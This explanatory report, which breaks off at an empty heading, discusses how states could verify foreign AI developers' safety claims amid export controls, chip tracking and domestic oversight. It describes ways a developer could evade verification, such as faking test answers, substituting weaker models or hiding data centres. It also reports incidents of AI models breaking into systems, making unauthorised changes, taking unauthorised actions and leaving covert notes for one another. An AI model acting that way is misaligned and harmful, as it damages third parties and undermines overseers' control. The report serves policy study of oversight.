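# Verifying the safety practices of AI developers when one state controls the chips, the cloud and the models

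## What does it mean to verify an AI developer from outside its country?

In international AI verification, one state, or a body that several states trust, checks what AI developers in another state say they have done. The idea comes from arms control. Governments may worry that advanced AI will help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or will escape human control, and still refuse to restrain their own developers because they cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives this as the main reason for wanting verification, since one-sided restraint could put the careful state at a disadvantage. The field is still young. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, while policymakers have paid intense attention to large-scale AI only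 since 2023.

Suppose State A announces that its leading developer tested a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and that the developer has trained nothing larger in secret. State B, a rival, has no particular reason to take A's word for it and would need other grounds for believing the claims. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the same problem for the United States and China, asking how each could check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI.

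A can support the half of its announcement about testing by handing over records, but no single record can show the other half, that a larger training run never happened.

### Chips, data centres and models

An AI industry has three main layers, together called the stack. At the bottom are the chips, specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Very few firms can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Above the chips are the data centres that house and power them, which a developer may own or rent from a cloud company. At the top are the models. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone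 who holds the weights can run the model.

Training is the computation that sets those weights. Engineers often measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of that scientific review. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. Most chips used for inference can also do training, according to *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work. So if A's officials told B's inspectors that a hall full of chips was only answering customers' questions, the inspectors could not confirm it from the chips alone.

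Deployment means putting a model to use, including inside the developer's own organisation. A's announcement mentions only release, so it would be literally true of a developer that ran an untested model in its own laboratories for six months and then tested it the week before the public launch.

An industry is vertically integrated when one owner controls several successive layers, and closed when foreign parties have no access to them. A company could be integrated but not closed if it designed its own chips, filled its own data centres with them, trained its own models there and still invited foreign testers in. In a closed national stack, chips, data centres and models are all controlled within one country, and no foreign party has access to any of them.

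### What closure takes away

Outsiders have had three places from which to see something of a foreign developer's work.

A foreign chip seller knows how many chips went to each buyer, and its government can build on that knowledge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes visits to the chips, video inspections of data centres, estimates of a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, and comparisons of a buyer's declared use with its line of business. The paper is mainly about enforcing export rules, but it also proposes these methods as practice for monitoring AI agreements. Even without such checks, outsiders can learn a good deal about who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. If the developer's country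 makes its own chips, no foreign firm has records of their sale.

The foreign cloud host can observe the developer more closely because the developer's work runs on its machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or host government could reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory sooner than an international inspector would, and to report it. They add that a failure to report could indicate complicity. If A's developer computes only at home, however, its host is under A's authority.

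Independent testers in other countries can also assess a developer's models. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Outsiders can also examine any model whose weights its developer publishes, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American businesses already use Chinese models of this kind widely. The committee's report warns that these models' behaviour and security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The report also recommends building American alternatives, so its sponsors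 have a reason to stress the danger, but the technical point does not depend on their motives.

Even with access, a tester sees only part of what B wants to know. Baker and colleagues note that checks on public products miss large deployments that a developer keeps private, that a dishonest developer may recognise the test and fake its answers, and that a model's behaviour does not reveal its training history. Testing the model A released also cannot show that no larger one exists. Domestic scrutiny has a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments of AI companies rest on public information and publicly accessible products.

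State control of the chips, cloud and models changes the security problem as well as the amount of evidence available. Someone checking a computer system can usually trust at least one party, such as the chip designer or the company running the data centre. Baker and colleagues assume that the designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the verifier on their government's orders. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said they don't normally plan for this sort of threat.

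### Judging compliance

Arms control has settled terms for much of this. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with an agreement. Monitoring is the part of verification that supplies the information. For example, officials might monitor a data centre with a camera, then use the footage to judge whether the agreement is being kept. Enforcement means using political pressure, sanctions or force to make a state comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

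AI adds another term, evaluation, which means a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the running example, an evaluation is what A's developer says it carried out, and verification is how B finds out whether it did. Either can succeed while the other fails. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could have perfect tests but no way to run them without exposing secrets, or could be unaware of the hidden model that most needed testing. B could also confirm beyond doubt that the developer ran its tests, even though the tests were poor. MIRI believes that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

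Going by the nuclear precedent, B does not have to be certain. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes treaties under which each side analysed the data itself and drew its own conclusion, almost always as a matter of judgement. The negotiators aimed to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond, and accepted that smaller ones might escape notice. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that imperfect checks also deter violations, because a potential violator can never be certain of going undetected.

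That is still a demanding standard for AI. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. B's task would be harder still because the company would have a state behind it.

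### Four things state B would have to establish

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose claim needs checking, here state A and its developer. The verifier is the party that checks it, here state B or an organisation acting for both states. The prover first declares which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. It does so through technology that protects its secrets, so that B can check the weights, data and code without taking a copy. The verifier then has to establish four things.

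1. The declared work happened as claimed. A's developer submits a record of how it trained the model, and B must find out whether that record describes the real run. B must also satisfy itself that the model in the test was the model that A released. Slipping a weaker model into the test is an obvious way to cheat.

2. The declared work has the required properties. A record can be perfectly accurate and still describe a breach, as when a developer openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacked approval. B has to confirm that the tests for dangerous abilities took place before release and gave the results A reported, perhaps by running tests of its own on the declared model.

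3. The known data centres did nothing else. The developer may have trained its declared model honestly and then used the same chips for a larger one that it left out of the record. B needs an account of the chips' time with no large block missing.

4. No hidden data centres exist. The larger model might have come from a site that A never declared, from an unlisted group of chips inside a known building, or from chips scattered over many places and working together.

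If all four hold, it follows logically that A cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, but in practice B will not be fully confident of any of them. Baker and colleagues use "large scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they concede that a dangerous deployment might not need that many. They count chip use rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up too little space to find.

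The first two items cover A's claim about testing, and the last two cover its claim about secret training. A verifier checking only a narrower claim can skip or simplify some of the work. B has to ask about every big collection of AI chips in the country because A promises "nothing larger in secret."

A developer that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. Suppose B would catch a false training record nine times out of ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five. A's developer will build the hidden data centre, and the whole arrangement will catch it only about one time in five. (Small violations spread over several items could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each item below the overall limit.) Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, the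 facilities that could host one get harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Closure makes the search harder still, because B no longer has foreign sales records to narrow it.

Some technical work addresses two of the four questions at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the prover can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. This would help check whether the record is true and whether the known site did anything else, but it cannot help with a site nobody knows about.

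### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers, each made up of similar methods. Any one layer, if fully built, could cover all four items on its own, so a state that used several would have backups.

- Security features inside the AI chips could log what the chips do and sign statements about it that a verifier can check from a distance, which is known as remote attestation.
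- Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, could copy or fingerprint the passing data for comparison with the declared work.
- Analogue sensors could measure physical quantities such as electric power, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place, while trusted computers rerun samples of that work.
- Whistleblower programmes could give the developer's staff a protected and narrowly limited way to report a violation.
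- Interviews with staff could bring out inconsistencies that nobody meant to reveal.
- National intelligence agencies could look for violations with their own sources and interception, with or without the prover's cooperation.

According to the paper, "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested", and a determined state would probably be able to get round the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that keeps its circle of accomplices small and closely watched.

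Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that most of the approaches they review need years of research and development. They are more hopeful about verification in the meantime, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors could enter a data centre, count the chips and leave cameras behind instead of relying on chips that report their own location, but only if state A let them in.

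## How closed are the American and Chinese AI stacks?

Neither country has a closed national stack yet. In China, domestic companies run the clouds, build the leading models and sell more than half of the AI chips, but they still train their most advanced models mostly on foreign chips. American companies lead in chip design, cloud computing and models, but rely on factories abroad to make nearly all their chips.

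### China's chips

Nvidia, the American company that leads the world in AI chips, had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before US export controls, according to an estimate by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By the first half of 2026, its share had fallen to 34 per cent, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs Ascend AI chips, had 28 per cent. Both figures are from the market researcher IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

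Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company concedes that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. His claim may not conflict with IDC's count, which stops in June, because he was speaking in the autumn. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that domestic suppliers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, together hold more than half the market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecasts of a far larger share.

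Beijing has pushed buyers in this direction. Chinese companies need official approval to import even Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres running on 80 per cent homegrown technology. Even if the government carries out the plan in full, a fifth of the network's technology could still be foreign.

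Market share makes China look more closed than it is to a verifier, who cares most about the largest training runs. Nvidia's position has held up best there, as the title of Li's article indicates. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, said it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on Nvidia's H800 chips. Training a large model on Chinese chips is possible. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors. But Huawei was using its own chips for its own model, which is the easiest case. Running finished models is easier to move to Chinese chips, and The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the company aims to make Ascend able to operate every AI model. Customers may well use Chinese chips for most of their inference some years before developers can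 do without American ones for training.

Making the chips is also a problem for China. SMIC, the country's largest chip foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend processors on an older generation of Dutch lithography machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced ones to China. Washington has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and in 2025 Huawei announced that its next Ascend chips would use memory of its own design. Smaller Chinese designers are now moving to domestic suppliers too, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Industry insiders cited in the article doubt that those suppliers have enough capacity, so the shift could be slow.

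### Clouds and models

China's cloud layer is much more closed than its chip layer. Amazon and Microsoft can sell cloud services on the mainland only through local partners, which operate the data centres. Alibaba and Huawei each design chips, run a cloud and train models, so a single Chinese company can already cover most of the stack.

The main opening is abroad. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia that they could not legally import. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself. When a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia this way, the Malaysian data-centre owner, the Singaporean operator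 and the American chip company all know something about it.

Google is the clearest American example of integration. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, puts them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips for their own clouds. Other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have mostly rented their computing, largely from American companies. Integration matters for verification even when a stack is not closed, because fewer outside companies hold relevant records. A developer that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company leaves records with both firms. Google's training runs can leave no records outside Google except chip orders with the manufacturer.

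Both countries are self-sufficient at the model layer, but Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their strongest models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses have widely adopted these models.

### What the remaining dependencies are worth

A foreign supplier can give a verifier information about its customer, and it can threaten to refuse that customer's next order. The usefulness of each depends on what the supplier sells.

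Taiwanese manufacturing offers the most information about the American stack and the most leverage over it. TSMC's customers include Nvidia and Google, so its order books are close to a full list of new American AI chips, and a count at the factory could start a wider inventory. Taiwan's government could in principle stop the supply within months, but this is hard to imagine because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

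Dutch control over lithography takes effect more slowly. A refusal by ASML to sell new machines does not affect those already in factories, although they need spare parts and visits from the company's engineers. ASML therefore knows roughly where the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is, including some of China's, but little about who ends up with the chips.

Every AI chip needs memory, so a supplier that stopped selling it would quickly delay production. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean and the other is American. Their sales to a chip company also show roughly the maximum number of chips it can finish. This information is already becoming scarcer for Chinese chips, partly because Washington cut off the sales.

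The host of a foreign data centre can see who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long. This applies to American developers as well, such as OpenAI, which announced a large site in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The host's government can inspect the building or shut it down.

Chinese open-weight models are the exception because the customer learns more than the supplier. An American company that downloads a Chinese model can study it for as long as it likes, and the developer can't take it back. Beijing could stop future releases, in which case American firms would lose a cheap product and American testers would lose their best view of Chinese models. Beijing gets almost no information about American developers in return for the models.

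Nearly all of this favours the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are its partners and have no obvious reason to share records of American orders with China. If state B in the running example were China, checking an American developer, it would already face a nearly closed stack.

### Export licensing as a source of information

The United States has gone furthest in using its position as a supplier to obtain regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, is trying to keep computing power from China rather than verify an agreement, but the reports show what a verifier could learn.

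The Bureau of Industry and Security eased direct chip sales to China in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, in practice those of the H200 class, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they also need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

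Renting was still a gap, so the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must apply for one. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to do so.

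Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, at one site or across several that work as a unit. If hosts are honest, the bureau should therefore learn about foreign hosting of far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

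The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau regards as likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if someone files monthly reports on the shipments (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres, foundries and exporters must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter licensing of their own chips.

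Nvidia has added a commercial condition, reportedly that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). To show that it complies, a provider would presumably have to reveal something about its customers.

This information would mainly help a verifier search for hidden data centres. A licence file can name the owner, the site, the customer and the number of chips, but it can't show whether the customer trained a model, tested it first or ran something else. For example, when the bureau applies the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, it has to rely on someone's account of what the chips are for. The files also belong to one government, and neither China nor an international inspectorate has any right to see them.

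### Location checks

A sales record shows where a chip was supposed to go. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips for the bureau's audits. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

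The software combines readings from the servers with the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because networks delay messages for many innocent reasons.

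Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, though the number is growing. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. For now it is a tool for customers who want to show that they are honest. Nvidia's announcement does not establish how well it would work on a customer who wanted to deceive.

Congress may require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately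 told him the opposite. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia now requires location checks from its own customers, so the industry's objection can hardly apply to every form of tracking.

As of 4 December the bill was not law. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed has now agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The House has separately passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Nvidia supports giving the November rule a basis in statute. The rule is interim, and the bureau is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

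### Why the leverage fades

Conditions on chip sales only affect buyers who still want the chips, and demand can change quickly. The US government first blocked sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and then allowed them, but by the time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had won permission to sell the chip, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips instead. The reporting and customer checks that came with the licences therefore applied to fewer chips than they would have a year or two earlier.

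According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from about 1.2 million a year earlier. If IDC's market shares count units, Chinese buyers took about two million chips in those six months, and about 1.3 million of them are not in Nvidia's records. Huawei and Cambricon know where most of those went, and both answer to the Chinese government. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) projects that their share will grow.

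Tighter controls can speed this up. A foreign host that loses its Chinese customers under the November rule can no longer attest to what they train, and those customers have more reason to compute at home. The same goes for manufacturing. The rule makes it harder for foreign foundries to show that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is not meant for AI data centres. The bureau values this because it gives the government "critical oversight" of such designers, but a designer that moves its orders to SMIC escapes that oversight. If Blackwell sales were banned, there would be no licensed Blackwell sales to track. Chips that report their location to an American company are also hard to sell in China, where officials already suspect foreign chips of containing backdoors.

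The bureau faced a trade-off between denying China chips and getting better records, and it chose denial. That may be right, since fewer chips matter more than better records if the aim is to slow Chinese AI. Someone who mainly wanted to be able to check compliance with a future agreement might prefer to keep selling chips, with conditions. I would not put much weight on that alternative, however, because Beijing was turning away from American chips even when it could have them.

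The loss is also gradual. A chip that Nvidia sold to a Chinese company in 2024 may run for years, and the record of its sale stays useful as long as the chip runs. The old records will cover a shrinking share of China's computing as domestic chips arrive and imported ones wear out.

The table sets out where each layer stands.

| Layer | Who controls it in China | Who controls it in the United States | What a foreign party can see today | What it would lose under full closure |
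|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and sale | Huawei and other domestic firms, with Nvidia still at about a third of the market | Nvidia, Google and other American firms | Washington sees licensed sales to China; Beijing sees very little of American sales | Sales records, buyers' names and location checks on new chips |
| Manufacturing, lithography and memory | SMIC and domestic memory makers, still using Dutch machines | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan, with Dutch machines and largely South Korean memory | Suppliers see order sizes and where their machines are | Order books, service visits and the power to refuse supplies |
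| Data centres and cloud | Domestic firms at home; foreign hosts for computing that developers rent abroad | American firms, with some sites abroad | Foreign hosts see the customer, the number of chips and the length of use | Any independent record of who used which chips, and when |
| Models | Domestic developers, many of which publish weights | Domestic developers, which mostly keep their strongest weights private | Anyone can test public products and examine published weights | Public products, downloads and foreign tests |

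### States that buy their chips

Most countries are far from having a closed stack. Malaysia and Brazil, for example, can build data centres and train models, but they have to import the advanced chips. A verifier checking a developer there could start from a foreign seller's list of deliveries, and the seller could make inspections a condition of the next delivery.

The quality of that list depends on the exporting country's rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but no administration enforced it, and the November rule rescinds it. Exporters now need licences for certain groups of countries and the five diversion risks, and for any data centre they know will serve Chinese customers on a large scale. For sales to many American allies, the exporter's own books may be the only record. If Huawei begins to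 export Ascend chips in quantity, buyers can also choose a supplier that reports to Beijing instead of Washington, and a verifier will need both governments' records to count the chips in a single country.

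## Which safety practices can be checked, and what do domestic regulators already see?

Records of chip sales can suggest how large a model state A's developer could train. They do not help B check A's other claim, that the developer tested its new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. For B to check this, the claim must be specific enough to be proven false. "We test our models thoroughly" is too vague, because almost any amount of testing would fit it.

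Baker and colleagues suggest restating each rule as a measurable property of the models, data and code that a developer uses at scale. Some safety practices can be restated this way with little loss, but others would lose most of their value.

### Six practices as checkable claims

Testing before release is the easiest safety practice to check. A developer could claim that it ran a named set of tests on the exact model it released, that it finished them before the release date, and that the model scored below a stated level on each test for dangerous abilities. The evidence would be dated logs, a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if they change) and a chance to rerun the tests. Baker and colleagues also suggest testing at regular intervals of training computation or benchmark performance, which would leave the developer less freedom to time tests for favorable results.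 Somebody still has to decide which abilities are dangerous, what score is too high, and how hard testers should try to bring them out.

Safeguards on a model in use are often filters and monitors, so a developer might claim that a filter screens every request to its public model and that a second system checks the answers. A random sample of the traffic would support this claim, provided B could also establish that the traffic came from the declared model. Whether the filter is strong enough is a matter of judgement. Baker and colleagues point out that even when a model proves easy to misuse, an outside tester may not know whether someone trained its safeguards away or whether they were weak from the start.

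It is awkward for A to show B that its model weights are well protected, because B is a likely thief. A could make a precise claim, such as that every copy of the weights is encrypted and only listed chips can decrypt it. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might eventually confirm a claim like this. They don't cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, but suggest that whistleblowers could reveal whether security rules that affect daily work apply to most employees in practice. The lack of any known theft is weak evidence of security, since a thief can copy the weights without removing the original. B would have to know the defences in detail to judge whether they would stop a capable intelligence service, and A has good reason not to reveal them.

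The usefulness of incident reporting depends largely on what counts as an incident. A recent Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and B could compare the time of each report with the company's internal logs. But the version that the state's Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model gained unintended internet access during a security test, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. The article mentions no injuries, so under that definition Meta could probably have complied without reporting the incident. B would also need to be confident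 that no incident went unreported, which is as hard to show as the absence of a secret training run.

A limit on training scale is the closest of the six to a physical measurement. The claim might be that no model used more than 10²⁶ operations. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, and a token is a fragment of a word. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 10²⁶. B could therefore work out the figure from the model's design and its training data, if it had reliable information about both. The Illinois text uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which models its duties cover, without capping anything, and it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the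 total. Otherwise a developer could stop just short of the line and carry on training under another name. The sum becomes harder, however, because during reinforcement learning a model generates much of its own practice material, and the parties would have to agree on whether to count that work. No count can settle whether 10²⁶ is where the danger begins.

Human oversight is the most loosely defined of the six practices. A developer could claim that a named person approved each release, or that AI agents inside the company cannot take certain actions until someone agrees. Approval records, access settings and staff interviews would be evidence for these claims, but they would not show whether the person understood the decision, had time to think about it or could safely have refused. Nolan describes how OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of the AI company Hugging Face to early May 2026,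 when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A rule requiring OpenAI to keep such records would not have been enough to prevent the breach, because someone also had to read them and act.

### True facts and poor practices

Suppose B confirms that a model used fewer than a given number of operations and got a low score on a risk test. Baker and colleagues say that finding out whether those limits address the danger that worried the governments would still take a separate analysis.

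The Illinois text requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering a list of subjects, and then to follow it. But the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own precautions. An auditor who checks compliance could therefore give a clean report to a company that followed a weak framework.

Similarly, what an authentic test result shows depends on how the test was set up. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by two American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute in effect cautioned Nolan's readers against making too much of the number, since the actions came from a few connected behaviours. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. A test on an isolated machine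 could not have produced those actions, and its clean result would have been just as authentic.

MIRI doubts that evaluators are keeping up with AI capabilities, and Baker and colleagues also consider existing tests limited at measuring how well safeguards reduce a risk. Baker and colleagues expect their methods to work for a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily for a rule about all of it, because handling the last small portion takes little computing. The methods may therefore miss a few dangerous documents.

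Verified facts are much more useful for identifying bad practices than for confirming good ones. If the logs show that A's developer finished its tests three days after the release, B can object without first settling what counts as a good test.

### What American authorities receive

The main federal channel is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their hacking ability. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

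Officials presented the framework to leading companies on 4 August and chose not to publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but that it defines neither condition clearly and appears to leave out open-weight models. During the review, the government would reportedly hold a model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit use by the developer's own employees. The limit on employees would matter a good deal to state B because it restricts use inside the company before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the framework published.

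Commentators dispute whether the review is really voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the order invokes no statute that could support compulsory permits and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counters by citing what happened after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress is a political opponent of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the result "de facto licensing". Their description of the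 pressure on companies seems fair. For a verifier, though, pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because a missing file is suspicious when the law requires every developer to submit its models but may mean nothing when submission is voluntary.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute that helped test Kimi K3, has a second voluntary channel, its testing agreements with American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards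 or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be classified. The results are probably the best evidence any government has about unreleased American models, but the announcement doesn't commit CAISI to publishing them.

Binding duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to send a state agency regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Most of these duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from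 disclosure to independent verification because it is the first to require a yearly outside audit.

The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Under the Senate's text, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The audit duty begins in January 2028, so none of this has happened yet.

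Congress could replace the Illinois system before the first audit. The FRONTIER Act, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), would create a national scheme. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed "independent verification organizations" would regularly assess the very largest developers, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and states could not impose new auditing and incident-reporting duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

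### What Chinese authorities receive

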